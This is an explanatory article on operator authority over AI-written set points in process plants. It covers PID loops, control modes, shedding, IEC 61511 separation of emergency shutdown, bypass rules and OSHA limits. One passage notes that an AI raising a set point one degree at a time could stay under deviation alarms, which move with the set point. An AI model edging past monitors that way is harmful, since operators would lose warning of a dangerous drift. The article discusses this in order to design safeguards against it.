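# Operator authority over AI-influenced set points in process plants, and its separation from emergency shutdown

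## How a plant is controlled, and who can change a set point

Refineries, chemical plants and gas plants run mostly under automatic control. Controllers hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near target values called *set points*, while operators in a control room watch the results and step in when something drifts. People used to choose the set points, sometimes with help from optimising software. AI systems now also recommend set points and, in some plants, write them directly to the controllers.

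An operator can usually replace the AI's set point with a different one. How far that authority should go depends partly on the plant's equipment, which also includes an emergency shutdown (ESD) system. The ESD system uses separate sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when normal control fails. Changing a set point does not change the ESD system. Disabling an ESD function can look similar on a screen, but it falls under different rules.

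### The feedback loop

In a hypothetical reactor, the reaction gives off heat, and coolant flowing through a jacket carries the heat away. The set point is 250 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, and a controller compares the measurement with the set point. If the reactor is too hot, the controller opens the coolant valve further. When the sensor registers the resulting fall in temperature, the controller closes the valve a little. This cycle is a feedback loop. The valve opening is the *manipulated variable*, which the controller adjusts to reach the set point.

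Most controllers in the chemical industry are of one type, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). This is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the present error, to the error accumulated over time and to the speed of change. Yokogawa's *DPharp Fieldbus Communication Type* (2023), a manual for instruments with a PID controller built in, gives the change in output at each step as

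Δoutput = K × [ΔPV + (ΔT/Ti) × (PV − SP) + (Td/ΔT) × Δ(ΔPV)]

Here PV is the measured value, SP is the set point, ΔT is the time between steps, K is the gain, and Ti and Td are the integral and derivative time constants. A separate setting determines whether a positive change opens or closes the valve.

The set point appears only in the middle term, so changing it does not make the valve jump. For example, a reactor's temperature controller might use Yokogawa's factory values (K = 1, Ti = 10 seconds), a one-second step and a sensor that reads from 0 to 400 °C. If an operator lowers the set point from 250 to 245 °C, the coolant valve starts opening at 0.125 percentage points per second. The valve would also jump 1.25 points at once if the set point appeared in the first term too.

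### What each layer does as the reactor heats up

The loop is one of many in the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the networked computers that run its normal control loops, alarms and operator screens. CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety in the United States, defines a basic process control system in its glossary as one that keeps equipment working "within normal production limits". Other safeguards take over outside those limits. On the example reactor the numbers are these:

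| Temperature | What the number is | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 240 to 260 °C | Permitted set-point range | The DCS, which should refuse any set point outside the band |
| 265 °C | Alarm | The operator |
| 275 °C | Trip | The ESD system |
| 285 °C | Safe upper limit | Nothing further; above it no one knows the reactor to be safe |

In the CCPS glossary, safe limits are the equipment's design limits, regardless of product quality. The 285 °C limit therefore comes from the vessel's design, whereas a plant might choose to run at 240 to 260 °C only because that range gives the right product.

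Suppose the coolant pump starts to fail and the temperature climbs by 2 °C a minute. The controller opens the coolant valve, soon fully, but the temperature keeps rising. The permitted range restricts only set points, so nothing happens when the temperature passes 260 °C. After seven and a half minutes the reactor reaches 265 °C and the alarm sounds. The operator has five minutes to start a spare pump or cut the feed. At 275 °C the ESD system trips the reactor by shutting the feed valve, regardless of what the temperature controller is doing or who wrote the last set point. The remaining ten degrees allow for the heat that the material already inside still releases. If the pressure rises too, a relief valve opens at its own fixed pressure and vents the vessel without any computer.

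*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes a trip from an interlock. A trip acts when the process has already passed a safe limit, and it should stay tripped until someone resets it, unless an automatic reset can be justified. An interlock blocks a control action that could start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system attempts it, and releases by itself once the hazardous condition clears. An interlock on the reactor, for example, might keep the feed valve shut while no coolant is flowing.

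Any of these layers can fail. For an ordinary control system, HSE accepts claimed failure rates no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11.4 years. HSE assumes that an operator misses the correct action about 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. *Risk Reduction*, a section of a GE control-system manual, defines the risk reduction factor as 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand, so an operator who fails 1 time in 10 has a factor of 10. If the trip fails 1 time in 100, its factor is 100, and the reactor passes 275 °C without tripping about once in 11.4 × 10 × 100 = 11,400 years. With no trip installed, the reactor would pass 275 °C about once in 114 years.

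That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, which is why IEC 61511, the international standard for shutdown systems in process plants, has requirements on separation. The layers must also be available. CCPS's *Layers of Protection* (2002) describes an unusual transfer of material into a vessel that had a high-pressure alarm, a pressure control system and a relief system. Someone had acknowledged the alarm earlier, thinking the instrument was faulty. The pressure control system vented into a second system that was out of service.

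A higher set point leaves less margin below the thresholds, which do not move. If the reactor is running at 260 °C when the pump fails, the alarm comes after two and a half minutes instead of seven and a half. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), another instrument maker's manual, also describes deviation alarms, which sound when the measurement strays too far from the set point. Because a deviation alarm moves with the set point, an AI that raised the set point one degree at a time could bring the reactor to 260 °C without triggering this alarm, and the fixed alarm at 265 °C would be the first warning.

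### Control modes: who writes the value

A loop's *control mode* decides who writes its set point or valve position. Foundation Fieldbus, an industry specification for digital instruments, defines eight modes, and Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* gives a short definition of each. These five are the ones in which a person or program is in charge:

| Mode | Who writes the set point | Who writes the output to the valve |
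|---|---|---|
| Manual | The loop does not use one | The operator |
| Automatic | The operator | The PID controller |
| Cascade | Another controller | The PID controller |
| Remote cascade | A supervisory program | The PID controller |
| Remote output | The loop does not use one | A supervisory program |

In manual mode, the operator sets the valve position directly, so a valve set to 40% stays 40% open however hot the reactor becomes. In automatic mode, the operator enters a temperature set point, such as 250 °C, and the controller adjusts the valve to hold the reactor at that temperature.

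Cascade control links two controllers and is commonly used for reactor temperature. The slower outer loop compares the reactor's temperature with its 250 °C set point and calculates how much coolant is needed. That figure becomes the set point of the faster inner loop, which moves the valve until the coolant flow matches. The operator still enters the 250 °C. But if the operator switches the inner loop to automatic, perhaps to steady the flow, the link breaks and the outer loop stops controlling the reactor's temperature, even though the inner loop still controls the coolant flow.

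In remote cascade mode, a program on another computer sets the set point, 250 °C in this example, and the PID controller works as before. In remote output mode, the program sets the controller's output directly, bypassing the PID calculation. The other three modes are for loops that are out of service, have lost their path to the valve, or are following a signal from elsewhere.

Each controller also stores a list of permitted modes. If an engineer leaves remote cascade off the list, no program can write that loop's set point. The controller records the target mode separately from the actual mode because the two can differ. For example, an operator may have selected remote cascade while a bad signal holds the loop in automatic. A screen that shows only the target mode would then mislead the operator about whether a program or the operator controls the set point.

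As delivered, Yokogawa's controller enforces the permitted set-point range on people but not on programs. In automatic mode it enforces a high limit, a low limit and limits on how fast the set point may move. In cascade and remote cascade modes it enforces the high and low limits only if an engineer has selected the option "Obey SP limits if Cas or RCas", and the parameter that holds this option is set to 0 at the factory. Selecting the option does not make the controller enforce the speed limits in these modes. Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual* gives the same rules for another instrument.

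On the example reactor, an engineer could enter limits of 240 and 260 °C, leave the option off and think that was enough. The controller would then reject a set point of 270 °C from an operator but accept it from an AI. This is one manufacturer's product, and a DCS may check values before they reach the controller. Still, a plant that connects an AI to its loops cannot assume that the limits on its operators also apply to the AI.

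If a program writes a set point of 270 °C and the controller limits it to 260 °C, the program needs a way to detect the change. Rosemount's controller sends the supervisory computer the set point that remains after limiting, but the program may not use it. In a panel of practitioners led by McMillan (2024) in *Ask the Automation Pros*, the engineer Michael Taube said that the few machine-learning applications he had seen did not account for a PID controller that had reached its limit.

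### When the supervisory program stops responding

A program that writes set points can crash or lose its network connection, so the controller runs a watchdog timer that restarts with each new value from the program. If no value arrives before the timer runs out, the controller marks the input as bad and drops to a simpler mode. Engineers call this *shedding*, and the conventional control that takes over is the fallback control. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on Emerson's user forum, a contributor explains that the remote modes of DeltaV, Emerson's DCS, shed when the timer setting, called the shed time, is greater than zero.

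In Rosemount's controller, remote cascade drops to automatic and remote output drops to manual. In automatic, the PID controller still holds the temperature, and the operator only has to decide whether the set point is a good one. When the loop drops to manual, the valve stays where it was and somebody has to start running the loop by hand immediately.

Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* lists eight shedding options, and half of them include a return. With "normal return", the target mode stays the same, so the loop goes back to the program once good values resume. With "no return", the target mode changes too, and a person has to hand the loop back to the program. No return looks like the more careful choice for an AI that has just failed for unknown reasons, but the plant loses some optimised running each time the network briefly fails.

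None of these switches should make the valve jump, which manufacturers call bumpless transfer. The PID formula helps prevent a jump because it adds a change to the valve's present position instead of computing a new position from scratch. A controller can also make its set point follow the measurement while in manual, so that there is no error to correct when automatic control resumes. As a side effect, if the operator takes the reactor into manual at 250 °C, lets it drift to 258 °C and then selects automatic, the controller will hold 258 °C until someone enters a new set point.

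A simple fallback can still be unsafe. In Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), the columnist John Rezabek describes a fired heater whose temperature rose above the sensor's range during a plant startup. By default, the controller treated the reading as unreliable, switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode, and the loop nearly burnt the heater. Rezabek still calls the default a viable strategy, because a broken sensor should not cut off fuel to a working heater. The right response to a lost signal depends on the process, so somebody has to choose it for each loop.

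A watchdog also detects only missing updates, so it will never trigger if an AI keeps writing a bad value every minute. Catching the bad value takes set-point limits, alarms and an attentive operator.

### Three ways for AI to act on a loop

*Advisory AI* recommends a value and a person enters it. Honeywell, a maker of control systems, sells such an assistant for its advanced control software, which Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control* describes from the company's 2026 user conference. When the control software runs into a constraint, the assistant ranks five corrective actions by their effect on the overall objective. The operator can change a recommendation, for instance by setting a reflux limit to 240 instead of the suggested 250, then press accept to load the new limit into the running controller. The operator keeps a full veto, but entering the value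 now takes one click, so the protection depends largely on how carefully the operator considers the recommendation before accepting it.

*AI that writes set points* works through remote cascade mode. The PID controller stays in place, and an operator can disconnect the AI by switching the controller to automatic. *AI that writes valve positions* replaces the PID controller's calculation, as in remote output mode. Both are closed-loop AI, meaning the values take effect without a person approving each one.

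*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns to set the position of a valve on a stirred-tank reactor. Its only action is to choose the valve opening u, between 0 and 1, from two temperature readings. At each moment its reward is −u² − 10⁶ × (C − C_ref)², where C is the concentration of the reactant and C_ref is the desired value. The weight on this reward grows over the run, so the settled state counts for more than the start. The trained function gave smoother control than the method it was compared with. The reward has no term for a temperature limit, so any such limit would have to come from equipment around the agent.

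Some AI retunes the PID controller instead of writing either kind of value. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that many learning methods add to the PID controller in ways like this rather than replace it. Retuning is harder for an operator to see, because the set point on the screen stays the same while the loop's behaviour changes.

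Engineers disagree about how directly AI should control valves. Neve, in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, argues that PID loops, interlocks and shutdowns need certainty, while AI gives only the most probable answer, so it should work beside the safety system as an adviser. This contrast is a little loose, because a trained network with fixed weights can return the same output for the same input every time. Testing is the harder problem. Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022), in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, point out that nobody can check an AI controller over all its possible inputs, and that bad behaviour may go unnoticed between the points engineers do check. McMillan reports "bizarre extrapolation beyond the data training set" from his own work with neural networks, which matters during an upset because the plant is then outside familiar conditions.

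Schöning and colleagues offer two designs. One runs a conventional controller alongside the AI and switches between them when, for example, a measurement crosses a threshold. They concede that the switching rule is harder to design than the conventional controller. In the other design, the conventional controller supplies the value and the AI can adjust it up or down by no more than a fixed amount. Engineers can test this design because they know the largest adjustment the AI can make. The permitted set-point range similarly limits an AI that writes set points, provided the DCS enforces it.

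### Override and bypass

Here, an *override* means that an operator replaces or rejects the AI's value while every protective function stays active. A *bypass* means that someone disables a protective function. Industry usage is looser. The glossary of EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, has a single entry, "Override, Bypass, Inhibit", for any means of preventing the shutdown system's normal operation. Fieldbus has a mode called local override and a parameter called BYPASS that skips the PID calculation, but neither is related to a trip.

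Suppose the AI has set the example reactor to 258 °C and the operator is concerned about the coolant flow. The operator can override the AI by entering 248 °C in automatic mode, or by switching to manual and opening the coolant valve directly. Manual control is the broadest form of override because set-point limits do not apply when a person sets the valve position. An operator in manual could close the coolant valve by mistake and raise the temperature. The alarm would still sound at 265 °C, and the ESD system would still trip the reactor at 275 °C. If a technician had bypassed the trip to test a sensor, only the operator's response to the alarm could keep the temperature from exceeding the safe upper limit.

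*Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019), published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the parent body of CCPS, describes a 1999 accident at an alumina plant. Operators used steam pressure to keep hot slurry moving, because it solidified if it stopped. The pressure control was in manual so that they could apply more pressure, and the high-pressure interlock was in bypass. Staff had also disabled relief valves that leaked. When the plant lost part of its electrical power, the pressure rose until a vessel burst, injuring 29 people.

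AIChE advises plant staff not to place automatic controls in manual, bypass interlocks or disable relief valves. This is a reasonable warning against a bad habit, but a ban on manual control would go too far as a rule for AI-written set points, because it would forbid the operator's most direct remedy for a bad value. In its own account of the cause, AIChE blames only the bypassed interlock and the disabled relief valves for letting the pressure reach a dangerous level. Manual control let the operators push too hard, but the missing safeguards were meant to stop them.

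An operator therefore needs to be able to take a loop back from an AI immediately and without asking permission, whereas bypassing a shutdown function needs authorisation, a time limit and some substitute protection. Designers need to make takeover easy without making bypasses easy. They have to decide which values the DCS should accept from a person and from an AI, what the loop should do in the minutes after a takeover, and what the operator must see and have practised to choose a better value than the AI's.

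## The IEC 61511 standard: a shutdown system independent of the control system

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61511, the standard for ESD systems, in 2003 and the second in 2016. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 text, with an amendment from 2017. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the committee that revises the standard, explains the 2016 edition clause by clause in a podcast.

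Most of the standard sets targets and leaves the design to the plant's engineers, who decide how far each shutdown function must reduce a risk and then show by calculation that it does. The targets come in four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level raises that factor tenfold. Some clauses are more prescriptive, including those on separation, operator screens, manual shutdown and bypasses, which determine what an operator or an AI working through the DCS can do to the ESD system.

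### Separate sensors, valves and logic

Hardly any plant builds its DCS to the requirements of IEC 61511. Clause 11.2.4 therefore requires the ESD system to be separate from the DCS and independent of it, at least enough that a DCS failure cannot compromise the protection. Engineers could instead build one combined system to the stricter requirements, but Marszal says this generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every set point change would need the approval and paperwork of a safety modification. Such a plant could not use an AI that adjusts set points every few minutes. Operators and programs can change set points freely only because the ESD system does not depend on those set points.

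In its guidance to the first edition, IEC (2003) lists four places where plants generally separate the two systems: sensors, valves, logic and wiring. To illustrate the risk of sharing, the guidance describes a single level sensor that serves both a level controller and a high-level trip. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve and the level rises. The trip does not act, because it receives the same low reading. On the example reactor, a shared temperature sensor stuck at 240 °C would make the controller close the coolant valve to warm the reactor. The trip, set at 275 °C, would not act because the reading would stay at 240 °C.

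IEC accepts a shared sensor only if the sensor's self-diagnostics detect enough of its dangerous failures and the ESD system can still make the process safe in time. IEC adds that these conditions are difficult to meet in practice, even at SIL 1. Functions at SIL 2 and above normally need their own sensors.

The same reasoning applies to valves, since a control valve that has stuck open cannot also stop the flow in an emergency. If the two systems do share a valve, the ESD system's command must override the DCS's. Designers usually use a solenoid valve, wired directly to the ESD system, to cut power to the actuator. The shared valve then moves to its safe position whatever an operator or an AI sends through the DCS.

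Separation still allows the systems to share readings. A plant can send the ESD sensor's signal to the DCS through an isolator, and the DCS can compare it with its own sensor's reading to detect a fault in either sensor. An AI could use these measurements too, provided it has no path back into the ESD system.

Separate equipment can still fail for the same reason. IEC 61511 allows plants to use the same technology for control and shutdown up to SIL 3, if they consider failures that both systems might share, such as software errors or plugged instrument lines. Using different technologies reduces the risk of shared failures, but maintenance staff may make more mistakes on unfamiliar products. People can also be a shared cause of failure. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, warns that when a plant integrates the two systems, the same team may engineer, modify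 and maintain both. It recommends separate teams, documents and procedures. By the same logic, a plant should be wary of using one AI tool to configure both systems.

The first edition also kept AI out of part of the shutdown logic. IEC (2003) required a formal assessment if a plant wanted to use a programmable controller for a SIL 2 function based on the controller's record in earlier service. The assessment had to show, among other things, that the system did not use AI.

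### The limit on credit for the control system

Plants often put protective functions in the DCS as well. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A full trip puts out the flame, and restarting the heater takes a long purge and relighting sequence. Many plants therefore program the DCS to turn the fuel down to a minimum flame first, and delay the trip for a time the tubes can withstand.

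That function makes the heater safer, and engineers may count it in their risk calculation, but clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition limits the credit for a protection layer in the DCS to a risk reduction factor of 10. Under the 2003 edition, anyone who claimed more had to design the control system to the full requirements of the standard.

Clause 9.3.4 lets engineers count one DCS protection layer against an event started by a DCS failure, and two against an event with another cause, such as a pump failure. If the heater's flow controller fails, they may count either the tube-temperature alarm or the minimum-flame function, but not both, because all three are in the same DCS. Marszal's own calculations support the limit. Two layers that share only the DCS's processor can together reach a risk reduction factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents three from reaching 1,000.

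A backup processor does not change this. In most DCSs the backup takes over only when the system detects a fault in the primary, so an undetected fault leaves the faulty processor in control. The 2016 edition does not treat the primary and backup processors as independent.

These rules are hard to apply to an AI that runs on its own server. A vendor could argue that a bad value from the AI starts outside the DCS, so the plant may count two DCS layers as protection against it, perhaps the permitted set-point range and the high-temperature alarm. The argument is weak because the bad value reaches the reactor through the same DCS that has to reject it or raise the alarm. It is safer to treat the AI as part of the control system and count only one of the two layers.

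### A worked risk calculation

Suppose the example reactor receives a dangerously high set point once every ten years. As before, the operator fails 1 time in 10 and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The relief valve also fails 1 time in 100. The vessel is in danger only if all three fail. The company's target is for this accident to happen no more than once every 100,000 years.

| What fails together | Calculation | Accidents per year | Compared with the target |
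|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each layer fails independently | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | Ten times better |
| The alarm shares the DCS fault | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | Just meets it |
| A shared sensor also defeats the trip | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 100 times worse |

The second row could describe a DCS that has frozen and neither corrects the bad set point nor sounds the alarm. The plant then loses only the alarm's factor of ten, which it could recover by running the alarm on separate equipment. The 2003 edition requires an alarm to be independent of the DCS if it alerts an operator to a dangerous fault in the ESD system itself that calls for action, such as closing a valve.

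The last two rows are pessimistic because they assume that the shared fault is present every time a bad set point arrives. But even if the shared sensor is faulty only 1% of the time, the plant still misses its target. The average is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and about 90% of that comes from the periods when the sensor is faulty.

The process itself can also make the layers fail together. A note in the standard gives the example of material plugging both the relief valve and the sensors of the ESD system. In a reactor that makes a sticky product, the relief valve in the third row might fail as well, and every bad set point would then lead to the accident.

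The rate of bad set points is the hardest number to justify when an AI writes them. An AI that writes one value a minute writes 525,600 a year. To cause the event only 0.1 times a year, no more than one in about 5.3 million of those values can be dangerous. Even ten years of faultless operation would be weak evidence for such a rate. If the true rate is once a year, the reactor only just meets its target with every layer working and independent. A permitted set-point range would help, if the DCS enforces it on values written by programs.

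In a note to the clause on modifications, IEC advises plants to review whether changes to the DCS, the process or the operating conditions affect how often the ESD system has to act. If the effect is adverse, the plant should check whether the existing risk reduction is still sufficient. Connecting an AI to the set points of a hazardous reactor clearly calls for that review, even though the ESD system itself is unchanged.

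### What an operator's screen may write

Operators usually monitor the ESD system on the same DCS screens that they use to run the plant. This lets them see everything in one place, but the DCS is less secure and less strictly managed than the ESD system. Kenexis explains in its episode on clause 11.7.2 that designers therefore have to consider how the DCS screens might fail. A note suggests preparing for an orderly shutdown in case all the displays fail. The information shown to operators may include whether the ESD system has acted, which functions are in bypass, and whether a sensor or valve has failed.

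The DCS should send very little to the ESD system. The two signals it routinely sends are bypasses and resets. Operators must not be able to change the ESD system's program from their screens. Marszal also rules out changing trip settings from the DCS, which he says some plants would like to do. Engineers make such changes through a separate maintenance computer, under a formal procedure. On the example reactor, an operator or an AI may move the set point anywhere between 240 and 260 °C, but neither should be able to move the trip from 275 °C.

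If the DCS writes a value to the ESD system, the plant has to confirm that the ESD system received it correctly. One method is for the ESD system to send the value back and act on it only after a second confirmation. The DCS also needs to limit which variables it can write to, so that a fault or a carelessly written program cannot change the others.

Batch plants are harder to protect when the safe limit changes with the recipe. Some dilute a reactive mixture with a liquid such as mineral oil, and the ESD system needs a new minimum flow for each batch. If somebody types 40 gallons a minute for a recipe that needs more, sending the number back and confirming it shows only that the ESD system received what was typed. Marszal suggests storing the recipes in the ESD system as well, so that it can compare the two values and prompt the operator about any difference. He recalls a batch plant where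 a conventional relief system, which he had insisted on against the owner's wishes, prevented an explosion that could have killed several colleagues. Limits from an AI that optimises recipes should go through the same comparison, because a dangerous limit can be transmitted as reliably as a safe one.

### Manual shutdown

An operator may see trouble before any measurement reaches its trip setting, or may find that a trip has failed. Clause 11.2.8 of the 2016 edition requires a manual way to operate the shutdown valves and other final equipment, such as an emergency stop button. The button must be independent of the logic solver, the part of the ESD system that determines when to trip. The plant's safety specification can make an exception.

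Marszal traces the independence requirement to a story told by Vic Maggioli, a DuPont engineer who long chaired the American committee behind an earlier version of the standard. According to Kenexis, a toilet overflowed on the floor above a plant's control cabinets in the 1980s. Water dripped onto the shutdown controller and energised all its outputs, which held every valve in its running position. The engineers had to cut or tear out wires to stop the plant. Marszal admits that the story may have grown over several hundred retellings.

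A switch wired between the logic solver and each valve would have solved that problem by cutting power to the valve, whatever the logic was doing. But a separate switch for every valve is expensive, especially if the control room is a mile away. A cheaper design puts one switch in the control cabinet that cuts power to everything, though someone has to run to the cabinet during the emergency. Some accidents are also too fast for any switch, such as an overspeeding turbine, which can destroy itself in less than a second.

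Most plants now rely on the logic solver instead. Their operators press either a button wired to it or a target on a DCS screen. Marszal said in July 2025 that the next edition would drop the phrase about independence from the logic solver, because modern safety controllers detect this kind of failure and shut the plant down automatically. He still advises engineers to record why they chose their arrangement. Other standards, such as those for boilers, may continue to require a hard-wired switch.

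His case against the old requirement is reasonable, but it concerns failures of the shutdown logic. A DCS that an AI writes to raises a separate concern. An on-screen stop button may not work when the DCS has frozen, and an operator who no longer trusts the control system should not have to use it to stop the plant. A physical button wired to the ESD system avoids both problems at moderate cost.

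Operators can sometimes stop a process through an ordinary override. If the fuel shutdown valve on a fired heater fails to close, for example, the operator can put the fuel controller in manual and set its output to zero. Marszal accepts this as an alternative to a separate switch, provided the plant documents it. The override protects against a failed shutdown valve but needs a working DCS.

The manual shutdown button is useful only if operators know when to press it. The 2003 edition requires plants to train them on the hazard each shutdown function protects against, its trip points and the actions they trigger, the bypass switches, and when to shut down the process manually.

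### Bypass and reset

Some bypasses are legitimate. A technician may need to test a sensor while the plant runs, or a pump may have a low-flow trip that would prevent it from starting. Under the standard, designers should keep the need for bypasses small. For the pump, Marszal recommends logic that suspends the trip at startup, so the operator doesn't have to bypass it and remember to restore it. The logic re-arms the trip once the flow is steady, or stops the pump if no flow appears within perhaps 30 seconds.

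For the remaining bypasses, clause 11.7.2.3 requires protection against unauthorised use, for example by keys or passwords together with effective management controls. Marszal describes a growing practice of putting the bypass controls on a dedicated computer in the shift supervisor's office. Board operators can see the state of the ESD system from their desks, but they must go to the supervisor to bypass any part of it. The computer records who made the change and when. The 2003 edition also requires an alarm or an operating procedure to alert the operator to any bypass, which matters most when someone outside the control room sets it.

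A bypass also needs a time limit and compensating measures, according to Kenexis's summary of clauses 11.8.4 to 11.8.6. How to enforce the limit is less settled. A note to clause 11.7.2.3 says that plants can consider enforcing time limits and a maximum number of simultaneous bypasses. Marszal warns engineers not to write code that trips the plant when the time runs out, and prefers administrative control. An alarm when the time expires would be a sensible compromise, since it prompts a decision without forcing a shutdown during a repair.

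On the example reactor, bypassing the trip raises the accident rate from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ a year. Marszal mentions 72 hours as a repair time engineers assume in such calculations. At the higher rate, 72 hours add about 8 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of an accident, almost as much as a year with the trip working. If everyone forgets the bypass and it stays on for a year, the accident rate for that year is ten times the plant's target. Bypassed safeguards also figured in the fatal explosion at Institute, West Virginia, in 2008.

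Compensating measures should replace the lost risk reduction. For a faulty ESD component that has no spare, the 2003 edition requires them to reduce risk at least as much as the working system did. The reactor's trip reduced risk by a factor of 100. A second operator watching the temperature would reduce it by a factor of only 10, if the operator fails 1 time in 10, as HSE assumes. The plant would need something more, such as a lower feed rate or a temporary independent trip. It could also make a dangerous set point less likely by switching the AI off and holding the set point at 240 °C until the repair is complete.

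Like HSE's guidance, the standard normally requires a deliberate reset after a trip. Kenexis summarises the 2016 clause as requiring an operator to intervene manually. IEC's guidance describes automatic restart as a potential hazard. A plant that restarted as soon as the temperature fell below 275 °C could feed the reactor again before anyone knew why it had overheated. Resetting the trip could also return control of the reactor to the AI without a separate decision, if the AI's loops go back to remote cascade as soon as good values resume. It makes sense to prevent this by choosing the "no return" option for those loops.

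The rules therefore restrict operators less when they start a shutdown than when they hold one off. The clause on manual shutdown mentions no key, password or approval, and the 2003 edition calls for bypasses to be installed so that alarms and manual shutdown still work. To hold off a shutdown, an operator needs permission and can do so only for a limited time. The rules differ because an unnecessary shutdown usually means lost production, while an unnecessary bypass reduces the plant's protection by a factor of 100 without changing anything operators can see in the process.

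A plant could apply the same rule to an AI by letting it request a shutdown but never write a bypass or a reset. The AI would also need to request shutdowns sparingly, because operators will soon disconnect an AI that stops the plant every week. The standard already requires the safety specification to state a maximum rate of false trips.

### The 2017 attack on shutdown controllers

These rules mostly address faults and mistakes, but someone may also try to defeat a shutdown system. In 2017, attackers reached the shutdown controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Kenexis describes what appears to be the same attack in its episode on engineering computers, although Marszal places it in the early 2020s.

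In his account, malicious software was running on the computer that engineers used to program the ESD system. This computer had a legitimate connection to the controllers for loading new programs, so the ESD system was separate but still had a path into its program. The controllers found that the data they received did not match what the engineering software had sent, and rejected it. Controllers that detected a fault went to their safe state and shut down part of the plant.

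Separating the sensors, valves and logic could not have prevented this, because the attackers did not need to go through any of them. The controllers' internal checks did more to protect the plant. Marszal credits the manufacturer's work in certifying the controllers for SIL 3, and doubts that every general-purpose controller would have caught the change.

The 2016 edition already covered this weakness. Clause 8.2.4 deals with cyber security, and clause 11.7.3.1 requires that no failure of the engineering computer can stop the ESD system from working. Under the second clause, plants may also have to disconnect the computer during normal operation, though some certified controllers may stay connected if their safety manual allows it. Marszal says that many users of other controllers ignore the requirement. Disconnecting the computer can be a burden at remote sites, where someone may have to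 drive for an hour through fields with toxic hydrogen sulphide to flip a switch.

The attack matters to a plant that installs an AI because the AI adds software and network connections to the control system. A plant could deny the AI access to every trip setting on the DCS and still put it on the same network as the engineering computer. Unplugging that computer between program changes is a simple way to break the path, even if the firewalls have mistakes.

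### When an abrupt shutdown is dangerous

Some processes cannot stop suddenly without causing an accident. In PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, the engineer Gary Rathwell recalls a high-pressure polyethylene reactor from about 1980 that a computer model controlled more quickly than operators could. If that control failed, an operator could not adjust the pressure fast enough to prevent a violent decomposition and release of gas. Such releases were known to break windows a mile away. But shutdown interlocks or a "kill switch" would probably have destroyed the ethylene compressor building and killed everyone inside.

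The engineers installed automatic sequences that took over when the reactor control failed. The sequences identified the state of the plant and then ramped the reactor down, held it steady or resumed high-pressure circulation. This account is one engineer's recollection, with no figures for how often the sequences ran and no information on whether they ever failed, but it shows why "off" is a poor definition of a safe state. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) draws the same distinction for legal purposes between an escalator, which anyone can generally stop safely with a red button, and a process plant, which may need a sequenced shutdown.

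IEC 61511 requires the safety specification to define the safe state for each shutdown function. The specification must also identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels venting at once and overloading the flare that burns the gas. Under the guidance, if a process has to stop in steps, engineers should specify the steps and may connect the emergency stop button to the shutdown logic.

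This exception conflicts with the old ideal of a button that works without the logic. On the polyethylene reactor, a switch that cut power to every valve at once might cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. The button therefore has to start a shutdown sequence, which needs to run on equipment independent of the DCS and the AI. Operators keep the right to stop the plant at any moment, but they do so by starting a procedure that engineers have worked out in advance.

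A fast process also limits what an operator can do after rejecting the AI's value. On the example reactor, the operator can switch the controller to manual and have several minutes to choose a better valve position. The pressure in Rathwell's reactor would change too fast for anyone to control by hand, so the override there should transfer control to an automatic fallback or start the shutdown sequence instead of switching to manual.

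## US process safety rules: operating limits and the authority to shut down

IEC 61511 covers the equipment that stops a process. Before a shutdown, operators work within limits that the plant sets, and in the United States a federal rule governs how plants set and change those limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), in 1992. It applies to plants that hold a threshold quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions.

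### What the employer has to write down

The rule requires each employer to work out the safe upper and lower limits of its own process and evaluate what would happen beyond them. It doesn't set temperatures or pressures itself. The example reactor has an upper limit of 285 °C. The lower limit matters too, because in some reactors a low temperature lets unreacted feed build up, and the feed then reacts all at once when the temperature recovers.

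The operating procedures must also include operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. A procedure for the reactor might require the operator to start the spare coolant pump at 265 °C and to cut the feed if the temperature is still rising two minutes later. The rule does not specify how far inside the safe limits a plant must operate. The employer sets the 25-degree margin between the top of the reactor's permitted range and its safe limit, and can also reduce it.

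Operators need training in these procedures before they run a process, and again at least every three years. The employer has to record how it verified that each operator understood the training. In a non-mandatory appendix, OSHA says that operating instructions for computer-controlled plants need to describe the software's logic, because it may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. Nobody can write out a neural network's logic in that way, but a plant can document which measurements the AI reads, which set points it writes, what it is designed to maximise and what the control loops do when it stops.

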